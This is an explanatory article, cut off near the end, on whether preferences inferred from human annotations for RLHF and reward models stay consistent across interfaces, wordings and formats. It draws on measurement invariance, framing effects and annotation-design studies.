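# Testing whether inferred human preferences stay the same across observation contexts

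## What it means for an inferred preference to hold across contexts

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from their behaviour, such as which of two answers they choose, how they rate an answer, or what they do next. Chatbot developers depend on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, a model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that this model scores highly.

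The context of a choice is the set of conditions under which a person makes it, such as the wording of the question, the layout of the screen or the occasion. If the inferred preference changes with the context, people may want something different in the new context, or the new context may have changed only their answers. Psychologists and survey researchers face the same problem with questionnaires. They call it measurement invariance when people who want the same thing answer the same way, whatever the context.

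An invented case shows the difficulty. A company collects choices between a long and a short answer to the same question. In one interface the two answers stand side by side on a wide screen, and people choose the longer one 70% of the time. In another they appear one after the other in a narrow window, and people choose the longer one 58% of the time. Statisticians often express such figures as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of one outcome divided by the chance of the other. Here the log-odds are 0.85 and 0.32. Suppose the samples are large enough to rule out luck. There are still at least four ways to read the gap:

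1. People want different things in the two settings. Those with the narrow window may be on their phones and in a hurry, with a real wish for less text.
2. They want the same things but answer more noisily. Scrolling back and forth makes the comparison harder, so more choices come down to a slip or a guess.
3. The interface pushes them. Perhaps the narrow window hides the end of a long answer, and people judge it by its opening.
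4. They have no settled preference about length, and put one together on the spot from whatever the screen makes prominent.

A different wish is a real difference because it would remain even if both interfaces measured preferences in the same way. Extra noise and the layout's influence are artifacts of how the company obtained the answers. The lack of a settled preference is not clearly either one. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) similarly sort annotators' responses into genuine preferences, preferences constructed on the spot, measurement artifacts, and "non-attitudes", which are answers from people who hold no view. They argue that each kind needs its own treatment. A genuine difference in values may justify a personalised model, while an artifact calls for a better instrument.

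Answers also change when the context stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same response pairs again after three days and favoured the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The changes could reflect noise or unsettled preferences.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each option has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks A over B is A's share of the two strengths together:

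P(A over B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Strengths of 7 and 3 give 70%. It is more convenient to work with the logarithm of the strength, which can take any value. If r(A) is the log-strength, or score, of A, the same formula becomes

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It is the inverse of the log-odds function, so the gap between two scores is the log-odds of choosing one option over the other. In the invented case, the longer answer leads by 0.85 in the wide interface and by 0.32 in the narrow one. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only such gaps matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. A score of 5 therefore has meaning only relative to another score.

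A reward model extends this to responses that nobody has compared yet. Lambert describes the standard construction. Engineers take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. They then show it pairs in which a person chose one response and rejected the other, and adjust its parameters to make the following loss small on average:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

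If a reward model scores the longer answer 0.85 higher than the shorter one, the loss is 0.36 each time someone chooses the longer answer and 1.20 each time someone chooses the shorter one. If people choose the longer answer 70% of the time, a difference of 0.85 gives the lowest average loss. Training a reward model is thus a form of logistic regression on differences between scores.

If we pool equal numbers of choices from the two interfaces, people chose the longer answer in 64% of them, and the best-fitting gap is 0.58, which is wrong for both interfaces. A reward model that takes only the prompt and the response as input cannot distinguish the interfaces, so it will average over the difference between them whether that difference is real or an artifact.

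Some models have a separate parameter for noise. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), each person has a set of weights on several qualities of a response, and the log-odds of a choice equal the weighted difference in quality divided by a "temperature". The weights sum to one. Without some such restriction, doubling all the weights and the temperature would leave the log-odds unchanged, so nobody could tell whether a person cared less or answered less reliably. With the restriction, and if the model is right about how people choose, a change in what someone wants appears in the weights and a change in noise in the temperature.

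Further pairs help distinguish the readings. If noise explains the whole drop from 70% to 58%, the narrow window divides the log-odds for every pair by the same factor, about 2.6. A pair where 90% chose the longer answer on the wide screen should then fall to 70%, and an evenly split pair should stay even. If the narrow window instead subtracts a fixed 0.52 from the log-odds of choosing the longer answer, the 90% pair should fall only to 84%, while the even pair should drop to 37%.

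So a handful of pairs can distinguish noise from a push. But if the pairs differ in length by about the same amount, a real fall in people's preference for length would also produce 84% and 37%. Distinguishing a push from a changed preference requires stating more carefully what the answers measure.

### The formal definition of invariance

Call the thing that the answers should reveal the latent variable: it might be how much a person values detail, or caution. Nobody observes it directly. Measurement invariance holds when

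P(answer | latent value, context) = P(answer | latent value)

The vertical bar means "given". Once the latent value is known, knowing the context does not improve the prediction of the answer. *Assessing Measurement Invariance With Bifactor IRT Models* (Zhang and Andersson, 2026) gives this definition with group membership in place of context, and allows the group to be associated with the latent variable. Invariance can therefore still hold if people on phones value detail less on average than people at desks. The definition excludes only an influence of context on the answer that bypasses what the person wants.

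The four readings have different implications for invariance. A real difference in wishes is compatible with it. A push from the layout violates it, and so does extra noise, though how visible the effect of noise is depends on the format. On a numerical rating scale, random error can leave the average unchanged and only spread the answers out, while in a choice between two options it pulls the percentages towards 50. If people have no settled preference, there may be no latent value for either side of the equation.

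Most of the theory was developed to compare groups of people, such as countries or age bands, but the definition doesn't require the contexts to be groups. In *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) include time points and methods of data collection among the contexts researchers may compare. They also warn against confusing invariance with equal scores. Invariant scores can be compared, but they may well differ. Two contexts may also yield the same average only because an artifact cancels a real difference.

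For ratings, the standard model of an answer is a straight line. An item is one question, rating scale or pair of responses, and

score = intercept + loading × latent value + error

The intercept is the score the model predicts for someone whose latent value is zero. The loading is how many points the score rises when the latent value rises by one.

Suppose people rate, from 1 to 7, how much they like an answer that includes a safety warning, and the latent variable is how much they value caution. With an intercept of 3.0 and a loading of 0.8, people with a latent value of 1 should give an average rating of 3.8. An average of 4.2 in a second context could mean that people there value caution more, with a latent value of 1.5. It could also mean that their latent value is 1, as in the first context, but the wording of the second questionnaire raised the intercept to 3.4.

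Researchers distinguish three increasingly strict levels of invariance. Configural invariance means that the same items measure the same latent variable in every context. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that a one-unit change in what people want moves each item by the same number of points in every context. Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well, and Leitgöb and colleagues explain that researchers need it before they compare averages. Most claims of the form "people want more caution here than there" are comparisons of averages, so they need scalar invariance.

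Differential item functioning (DIF) is the failure of invariance in a single item, where people with the same latent value answer that item differently in different contexts. DIF is uniform when only the item's intercept differs and non-uniform when its loading differs too, in which case the size of the discrepancy depends on the person's latent value.

A second item would help show whether the rating of 4.2 reflects a change in preference or the wording of the first item. If the second item's loading is 0.4 and people value caution more by half a unit, its average should rise by 0.2. If the first item's wording explains the rating, the second item's average should not change. But this test cannot distinguish a context in which people want more caution from one that raises every item in proportion to its loading, no matter how many answers the company collects. *Differential Item Functioning*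 (Wallin and Huang, 2026) shows why algebraically. Adding a constant to everyone's latent value in one context, and subtracting the loading times that constant from every item's intercept, leaves the predicted answers unchanged.

To separate a change in the latent variable from a change in how the items work, the analyst uses an anchor, an item assumed to work identically in both contexts. The anchor's intercept is held fixed across contexts, so any shift in its average must come from the latent variable. If the assumption is false, the analyst still gets an estimate of what people want, but it includes part of the artifact. Procedures for testing the levels of invariance, and for finding DIF when it is unclear which items are valid anchors, address this problem.

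### Qualities of people and qualities of responses

The phrase "latent variable" covers two different arrangements in preference data, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

In the first arrangement, the latent variable belongs to a person. In *EpiPersona* (2026), for example, each person has an unobserved reward function, which the system infers from that person's choices between responses. The response pairs work like the questions in a personality test. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) follows this parallel almost literally, using a table with one row per user and one column per response pair. A standard matrix decomposition then splits the table into numbers that describe the users and numbers that describe the pairs.

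The item equation carries over with log-odds on the left-hand side. Take a pair in which response A is the more cautious:

log-odds of choosing A = intercept + loading × how much the person values caution

Here the loading reflects how much more cautious A is than B, and the intercept covers everything else that favours A, such as better prose. Invariance means that two people who value caution equally have the same chance of choosing A, whichever interface each one uses.

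In the other arrangement the latent variable belongs to the response. The question is how helpful, or how hateful, a text is, and the items are ratings of its attributes. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, worked this out for 50,070 social media comments. Some 11,143 annotators rated comments on ten attributes, among them respect, insult and dehumanisation, and a statistical model combined the ratings into one score per comment:

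log-odds of a rating over the next lower one = comment's score − item's difficulty − rater's severity − threshold for that rating

A difficult item is one that people endorse only for extreme comments. In this model, a severe rater is one who needs more convincing before calling anything hateful. Invariance here requires the ten items to work the same way for every rater.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested whether that holds when language models do the rating. They gave comments from the same collection to nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and estimated a scale from the models' ratings alone. This scale ranked the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (rank correlation 0.916). But on the items for dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models had a much higher threshold than people did, relative to the milder items, and comparing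 only the rankings would have missed this difference.

Disagreement between raters is the signal when the latent variable belongs to the person, since it shows who values what, but it is something to model and remove when the variable belongs to the response. Kennedy and colleagues expect raters of very different severity to give the same comment different ratings, and do not count that against the data, but they need each rater to understand the items consistently.

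Annotators can be consistent over time without measuring the same thing as each other. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. All three could give exactly the same ratings a month later, but repeating the ratings, however many times, would not reveal that they were measuring different things under one label.

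A standard reward model belongs to the response side because it gives each response one score and treats everyone who made a choice as interchangeable. In the invented case, its developers would be inclined to conclude that long answers are less good in the narrow window, when the change may be in how much people care about length. The two arrangements can also lead to different conclusions about the same project. Raters might score each answer's thoroughness identically in both interfaces, so the attribute ratings pass every test, even though thoroughness has half as much weight in people's choices in one interface as in the other.

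### Framing effects and preference reversals

Decision researchers treated invariance as a requirement of rationality. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, divides it into two parts. Description invariance means that a preference does not depend on how the options are described. Procedure invariance means that it does not depend on the method of asking. Preference data for AI can violate both, because rewording a question changes the description and switching from ratings to choices changes the procedure.

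The best-known failures of description invariance are framing effects. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment on treatments for lung cancer. Some participants read how many of 100 patients survive each stage of surgery or radiation therapy, and others read how many die. Both versions gave the same facts, since 90 patients surviving an operation means that 10 die. Radiation, which kills no one during treatment, was preferred by 18% of those who read about survival and 44% of those who read about deaths. This is a shift of about 1.3 in log-odds, more than twice the gap between the two invented interfaces. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

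Procedure invariance fails in preference reversals, which Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, demonstrated with pairs of bets. They later repeated the experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One pair, with chips worth 25 cents each, looked like this:

| | Chance of winning | Win | Chance of losing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
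| Safe bet | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 1 in 12 | 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 10 in 12 | 5 chips |

The safe bet and the long shot are each worth 9 chips on average. When gamblers had to choose between them, they split about evenly. When they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% priced the long shot higher. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% did so. An observer would conclude that the two bets were equally popular after seeing only the choices, but that the long shot was far more popular after seeing only the prices.

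One possible explanation is that people's preferences are circular, so no consistent ranking exists. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this experimentally in *The causes of preference reversal*. Between 40% and 50% of responses showed a reversal, but only a tenth of those reversals came from circular preferences. The rest were failures of procedure invariance, mainly because people overpriced the long shot, asking for a sum they would have preferred to the bet itself. They suggest this happens because a question about money draws attention to the amounts of money on offer. In line with this, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners.

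Slovic cautions against concluding that choices show the true preference and prices distort it. "Overpricing" describes a discrepancy between two procedures and does not establish which one is inaccurate. Likewise, even solid proof that the gap between 70% and 58% is an artifact would not show whether the wide screen or the narrow one comes closer to what people want.

Slovic takes the more radical view that people often construct a preference as they answer. He quotes a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. The measurement model, with its latent value and error term, corresponds to the first umpire, because it assumes that people already have a preference and report it imperfectly, whereas Slovic thinks the evidence favours the third.

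There is some evidence against taking this too far. Economists tried for years to eliminate preference reversals with higher stakes and clearer instructions, and mostly failed. Two teams succeeded using experimental markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. So people can arrive at consistent answers under the right conditions. It is much harder to say whether those answers reflected a preference they had from the start or one they learned in the market.

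## Choosing the contexts to compare

Before testing for invariance, an analyst has to choose the contexts and state whether the preference should change between them. Swapping the positions of two answers on the screen, or rewording the question without changing its meaning, should not change a preference. Higher stakes, a different role or a new topic may legitimately change it. For example, the same person can want a cautious answer about a child's medicine and a blunt one about a film.

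### Why no statistic can settle which changes are irrelevant

In the invented case, people chose the longer answer 70% of the time in one context and 58% in another. If the contexts differ only in which answer comes first, the gap is an artifact. But if people in one context are preparing for a meeting and people in the other are passing time on a train, the gap may well be a real difference in preferences. We can't tell these cases apart from the percentages alone, because they are the same in both.

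Tests with several items and an anchor do better, but they require researchers to define the latent variable first. For example, if the variable is how much detail a person wants right now, hurry lowers it, and a gap between hurried and unhurried people is a real difference in preference. If the variable is instead how much detail people want when they have time to read, hurry changes their answers without changing the variable.

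Ghafouri and colleagues had to make such a judgment when they looked for equivalent wordings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to find seven pairs of prompts, then decided from the content that three pairs were equivalent and that in the other four, one prompt deserved a higher rating. In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons on the equivalent pairs, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

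Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the gaps in the ratings to surface wording. A reader could object that the prompts also differ slightly in meaning, because maximising power sounds like an engineer's goal and ignoring alarms doesn't. From the same ratings, that reader would count fewer of the gaps as artifacts.

Sometimes the judgment is implicit in how the data are processed. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo compare each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice flipped, which makes sense only if order is irrelevant.

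It helps to ask whether people would stand by the difference if they saw their answers in both contexts. They probably would if they had wanted more caution on a medical question, but not if they had just picked whichever answer came first. It also helps to ask whether the change in context will occur where people use the AI system. Users may well be in a hurry, but they rarely see two AI answers side by side.

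Some cases remain awkward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people changed their annotations because they believed their answers would shape an AI system. Some overrode their own judgment to teach the system a norm. They might well stand by those answers, even though they would have chosen differently for themselves.

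### Fixed preferences and preferences that depend on the situation

The choice of contexts also depends on what one thinks a preference is. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explicitly adopt the usual RLHF assumption that each person has a fixed reward function, which assigns a value to every outcome. They try to change how people express their preferences without changing this function, so any effect of the question is an artifact by definition. Ghafouri and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable when annotators agree on what they are judging, hold lasting views about it, and use an interface that does not distort those views. They expect many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer to meet these conditions.

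In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) start from the observation that the same person finds different things acceptable at different times and places. People behave differently with friends, with family and at the office, and a writing assistant for a fantasy game should be able to describe violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten. If what people find acceptable does vary this way, averaging over situations could produce a preference that nobody holds in any of them.

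The two views conflict less than they seem to. The kindergarten is a place where people would use the AI, whereas the wording of a question belongs to the way researchers obtain an answer. A person's wishes can vary from one use to another and still produce the same answers, for any given use, however the researchers ask:

P(answer | latent value for this use, way of asking) = P(answer | latent value for this use)

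The view that preferences are fixed adds the claim that the latent value is the same for every use. An analyst can test the equation without accepting that claim, as long as the data record both the use people had in mind and how they were asked.

Slovic's view that preferences are constructed makes it harder to separate legitimate influences from effects of the question, because the way of asking helps create the preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, developers can often treat this as a weak preference and train on it. They make an exception when the variation depends on wording or order, which they think a model should not learn. Someone therefore still has to decide which influences are legitimate.

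### How the form and the question move answers

Lambert calls designing annotation interfaces more an art than a science, because the effects of subtle changes are not well understood. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly a survey and that developers disclose too little about how they run it. Survey researchers have known for decades that asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertising gets different answers from asking whether it should "allow" the ads.

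Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of experiment to training data in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They randomly assigned 917 people in the United States to one of five versions of a form for labelling tweets as offensive language, hate speech, both or neither. Every version covered the same 3,000 tweets, with three annotators per tweet.

| Version of the form | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
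|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The tweets were the same and people were randomly assigned to forms, so the form probably caused the larger gaps. People applied each label least often when both appeared on one screen. They also labelled fewer tweets offensive when they did that task second, after a full batch of hate-speech judgments, which Kern and colleagues suspect was due to fatigue.

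The differences in labels also affected the models trained on them. Classifiers trained to detect offensive language using the one-screen labels reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on offensive and inoffensive tweets) of 0.772 on a test set pooled from all five versions. Classifiers trained on labels from the other versions reached between 0.792 and 0.802.

Kern and colleagues do not claim that one form is right. They write that the effects of the form are noise if each tweet has a single true label, but that choosing a form changes the concept itself if all five versions are equally valid.

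Three years later, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same tweets to seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4. They ran 12 task designs three times each, varying whether the model gave the two labels together, whether it saw tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and whether it also reported its confidence. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, median agreement was 0.91 between runs of the same design and 0.76 between designs. Repeating only one design would have made the labels seem more dependable than they were.

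The share of tweets labelled offensive varied more across the models' designs than across the human forms, with standard deviations of 4.6 and 3.3 percentage points. For hate speech, the standard deviations were 5.1 and 2.7 points. These figures exclude the designs that asked for confidence, which the human forms never did, but the remaining designs still differ from the human forms. Asking for both labels together lowered the rate of offensive labels by 6.0 points among people but raised it by 2.7 points among models. The contexts that affect human annotators therefore poorly predict which contexts affect language models.

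Bansal and colleagues changed the response format. People rated answers from a small language model one at a time, from 1 to 7, and also compared them in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The headline finding was that the two formats disagreed on 59.4% of 500 comparisons. But in 45% of the comparisons, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, and the two gave opposite winners in only 14.2%. Ratings gave more ties than direct comparisons did (40.8% against 30.9%).

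Some of this disagreement would have appeared without any change of format. When a fourth annotator compared pairs that three others had already compared, they matched the majority 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side said "equal". By the same rule, the two formats agreed 63% of the time. The comparison is rough because the sets of judgments differ, but it suggests that the change of format added little disagreement.

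The second half of the study provides better evidence for an effect of format. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, used each to pick the best of 64 answers, and had people judge the picks against a reference model's answers. When the judges made pairwise comparisons, the ranking-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When the judges gave ratings, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. So a developer could conclude that rankings are much better training data than ratings, or no better, depending on the evaluation format.

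Researchers in these studies couldn't check the answers against what annotators actually wanted. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got closer by teaching participants which outcomes to prefer, using the points in a delivery game. Participants then chose between pairs of short routes. They could add up the points within each route, or judge how far each route departs from the best possible play. Under the second method, a route heading for the destination can beat one that has collected more points so far.

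Nine people answered each of three versions of the question. "Which path do you prefer?" was the neutral version. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly towards adding up points (p < 0.05). "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards judging the play, but not significantly. Training people to apply one of these two rules had clearer effects (ten people per group, p < 0.01 for both rules), although training in the second rule did not carry over to a new game. In a version of the game with random teleports, one wording significantly shifted choices towards a rule it was not meant to favour. The tests compared individual choices and the groups were tiny, so these p-values are weak evidence of how people in general would respond.

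Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat the shifts as changes in how people expressed their preferences, since everyone had learned the same points. But asking about immediate outcomes is a different question from asking which path someone prefers. A careful person could answer the two differently without being inconsistent, so an analyst should not list them as equivalent wordings.

### Reflection before labelling

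A context that changes what people are thinking about is harder to classify. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked 104 people to rate the harmfulness of ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender on a scale from 1 to 5. Before rating, 60 of them read a short scenario and discussed their own related experience with a chatbot. The chatbot turned the conversation into a first-person story that they could consult while rating. The other 44 rated the posts without these steps.

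Reflection raised the average harm rating from 2.78 to 3.12 (p = 0.029). It may have brought relevant knowledge to mind. Participants may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to find harm, and rated the posts accordingly. Munir and colleagues argue against the second explanation because disagreement also rose. For the average post, the spread of ratings, measured as entropy, increased from 1.88 to 2.05 bits, whereas pressure towards one expected answer should have reduced it. The posts about gender fit their argument best because their average rating hardly changed (2.94 to 2.88) while the spread grew most. Still, pressure that affects some people more than others could also increase disagreement.

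Even if reflection did bring knowledge to mind, it is unclear which ratings a developer should use. If preferences are fixed, the ratings made after reflection look like better measurements. If preferences depend on the situation, those ratings are judgments made in a different state of mind, and the choice depends on whose reactions the system should predict. The researchers wrote the 30 posts so that a reader's background would matter, and they expect smaller effects on ordinary material.

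### Stated priorities and ratings of responses

Developers also learn preferences by asking users directly, for instance on a settings page where users describe the answers they like. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined whether such statements match the ratings people give, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first marked, from 0 to 100, how important it was to them that an AI's responses be factual, safe, creative and so on. They held up to seven conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four models responded to the same message, and the participant rated every response from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 responses from 21 models, rated by 1,396 people.

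If both contexts reveal the same preferences, people who care more about factuality than about other qualities should reward it more in their ratings. Chen and colleagues expressed this as

weight on an attribute = average weight + link × stated importance

The weight is how many more rating points an answer gets when it has more of the attribute. Stated importance is how far a person placed the attribute above or below their own average. A link of zero between the two means that knowing someone's stated priorities does not help predict what they reward. The researchers compared only answers to the same message from the same person, which removes differences between generous and harsh raters.

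They averaged the link over seven attributes and measured each attribute in three ways:

| Measure of the attribute | For factuality | Average link (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| One feature of the text | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 (0.09) |
| A weighted mix of twelve text features | Weights chosen to predict how factual people found an answer | 0.33 (0.14) |
| Other participants' perceptions | How factual they found the chosen answers of the same model | 0.85 (0.23) |

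Judging by the third measure, people's priorities seem to carry over into their ratings, but an analyst who had only the first measure might conclude that people have little insight into what they like.

The single text features were poor measures of the qualities they were meant to capture. Participants found answers with more numbers and names hardly more factual (a standardised association of 0.01), and they did not find answers with more warnings safer (−0.01). Length, which the researchers had not meant as a measure of factuality, was more strongly associated with perceived factuality (0.09). The survey item and the text feature with the same label did not reflect the same latent variable, which resembles a failure of configural invariance and makes comparing their weights uninformative.

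The high figure for perceptions could arise because models that seem good in one respect tend to seem good in all of them. The seven perceived qualities have an average correlation of 0.92 across the 21 models. Chen and colleagues therefore removed the shared component, which left a smaller but still clear link of 0.29. The match is also specific to the attribute, since the average link was −0.06 when they paired each priority with the perceptions of a different attribute, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs in the same kind of model.

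Noise may also account for part of the pattern. An average of many people's perceptions is less noisy than a formula applied to one text, and noise weakens any link. The mix of text features predicted individual perceptions poorly. The difference between 0.00 and 0.85 is statistically clear, but the difference between 0.33 and 0.85 is not. The researchers planned the tests of single text features and of other participants' perceptions in advance, but they added the mix of features and the comparison of the three measures later, so that comparison needs to be repeated on new data.

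Participants rewarded length most strongly, although the researchers had never asked them to prioritise it. An answer one standard deviation longer earned 5.6 more points. Participants' relative priorities did not predict how much they rewarded length, but those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded it less. This held when Chen and colleagues counted only earlier conversations. Oddly, requests in the same conversation showed no detectable link. The software that searched the comments for requests missed roughly four out of five, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It still seems wise to ask people about length directly if their ratings depend on it.

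The weights also differed by topic. In conversations about controversial subjects, an extra standard deviation of length added 1.7 points more than it did in other conversations, and the penalty for refusals and AI disclaimers was 1.2 points smaller. People may reasonably want fuller answers on contested issues and mind refusals less. But they also wrote different messages and received different answers in those conversations, so the differences in the weights could be an artifact.

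These results give some support to both views of preference. Some people consistently rewarded length more than others did across their conversations. For most features, though, the weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. The order of the survey items, which should make no difference, changed importance ratings by at most 1.4 points out of 100.

### Contexts worth testing

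The expected effects below come mostly from single studies, and the effects for answer order, stakes and role are guesses. An analyst should write down the middle column before looking at any data.

| Change of context | Should the preference stay the same? | Expected effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the two answers | Yes | More choices for one position |
| Order of survey items | Yes | Little or none |
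| Equivalent wording | Yes, once someone has judged the meanings equal | Large gaps for some people, in no consistent direction |
| Related labels on one screen instead of two | Usually | Fewer positive labels from people; for offensive language, more from language models |
| Second batch instead of first | Yes | Fewer positive labels |
| Ratings instead of pairwise choices | Yes | More ties |
| Reflection on one's own experience | Disputed | Higher harm ratings and more disagreement |
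| Stated priorities instead of ratings | Yes, if both measure the same attribute | Weak match for text features, better for perceived qualities |
| Controversial topic | It may change | More reward for length, smaller penalty for refusals |
| Higher stakes | It may change | More weight on caution |
| Different role, such as teacher or game writer | It may change | Depends on the role |

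## Collecting data that can separate context from noise

People contradict themselves even when the context stays the same, so comparing their choices across two contexts isn't enough to show that context matters. Suppose a company shows people the same pairs of answers in its wide and narrow interfaces, and 16% of their choices differ between the two. To know whether the interface matters, the company also needs to know how many choices would have differed if people had used the same interface twice.

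### Designing the comparison

The first step is to use the same items in every context. If people on wide screens compare medical answers and people on narrow screens compare jokes, the difference in subject may explain any gap between their preferences. Using the same items makes the task less realistic, though, because people have to judge answers to questions they did not ask. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) instead let 1,500 participants talk to chatbots about whatever they liked, and they acknowledge that this freedom makes controlled experiments harder.

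The analyst then decides who answers in which context. The simplest method is to assign each person to one interface at random. In ordinary usage data, people with narrow windows may be younger or busier than people with wide ones. With random assignment and enough people, the two groups are alike on average in age, patience, taste and everything else, including things nobody measured. Each person answers only once, but the company needs many people, and uneven dropout can make the groups differ again. If the narrow window annoys impatient people so much that they quit, those who remain will be more patient on average than the other group.

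Even with random assignment, the context may change the preference itself. The experiment would show that the narrow window caused the gap, but not whether the window changed what people want or only their answers.

Alternatively, the same people can answer in both interfaces, which removes differences between people from the comparison and gives more precise results. Suppose 400 people judge a pair once, half of them in each interface, and 70% choose the longer answer in one interface and 58% in the other. The standard error of the 12-point gap is about 4.8 points. If 200 people judge the pair in both interfaces and 20% of them switch, the standard error of the same 12-point gap is about 3.0 points. This design also shows which people switched. However, the first context can affect answers in the second through memory, boredom or practice.

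Half the people should start with the wide screen and half with the narrow one, so that these effects aren't mistaken for effects of the interface. This is called counterbalancing, and it adds only a little administrative work. It fails when only one of the two orders affects later answers. For example, someone who has read a long answer in full on the wide screen already knows what the narrow window hides, but starting with the narrow window gives no such advantage. As a check, the analyst can compare only the answers from each person's first interface, which form a smaller experiment with random assignment.

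Some items should appear twice within each context, to measure how often people change their answers when the context stays the same. Repeats require extra answers, and people who recognise a pair may repeat their earlier choice. Researchers often disguise repeats by swapping the two options, but then someone who always picks the option on the left will seem to have changed their mind. Researchers should therefore swap the options equally often within and between contexts, so that this habit affects both comparisons to the same degree.

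Finally, each latent variable needs several items, so that a peculiarity of one pair isn't mistaken for a change in preference. Four rating items per latent variable is a sensible minimum, because a model with one latent variable and three items has enough free parameters to fit almost any data, so its structure can't be tested. At least one item should be a plausible anchor. Adding more items makes sessions longer and participants more tired.

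### The noise floor

Suppose that 10% of choices flip when people judge a pair twice in the same interface, and 16% flip when they judge it once in each. Let f be the share of preferences that reversed between the interfaces. Where the preference stayed the same, 10% of choices flip as before. Where it reversed, 90% flip, because noise now makes the two answers agree 10% of the time. So

0.10(1 − f) + 0.90f = 0.16

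which gives f = 0.06 / 0.80 = 0.075. Only 7.5% of preferences reversed, less than half of what the raw 16% suggests. Subtracting 10 from 16 gives 6%, which is slightly too low because noise also hides some reversals.

The calculation assumes that both interfaces are equally noisy, so both contexts need repeats to check this. If 20% of choices flip on repetition in the narrow window and 10% on the wide screen, noise alone would make 15.4% flip between them. An observed 16% would then imply that less than 1% of preferences reversed.

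It also assumes that noise is independent from one answer to the next. Suppose people recognise repeated pairs in the same interface but not in a different one, and that without this memory 14% of choices would have flipped instead of 10%. The right estimate would then be 2.8%. The estimate could also be too low if some pairs are closer calls than others. If all the reversals happened on pairs where 30% of choices flip anyway, 15% of preferences would have to reverse to produce the same extra six points.

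With 1,000 choices repeated within a context and 1,000 repeated between contexts, sampling error gives f a 95% interval of about 4% to 11%. With 200 of each, the interval is about 0% to 15%. Both intervals are too narrow if the same few people supplied most of the answers.

A similar calculation works for ratings, using variances. If two ratings of the same answer have a root-mean-square difference of 12 points within a context and 15 points between contexts, the variance due to the context is 15² − 12² = 81, which corresponds to a typical change of 9 points.

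The noise floor doesn't show why a preference seems to have reversed. The 7.5% could include both people who wanted something different and people who answered differently because of the layout. It excludes people whose preference became weaker or stronger without reversing.

### How often people change their answers

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated questions over up to ten sessions in two weeks. In the larger of two studies, with 82 recruits, six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their characteristics shuffled. People gave their own most common answer about 99% of the time on three scenarios where almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial ones. Accidental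 clicks probably explain few of the changes, because a pop-up window asked people to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials.

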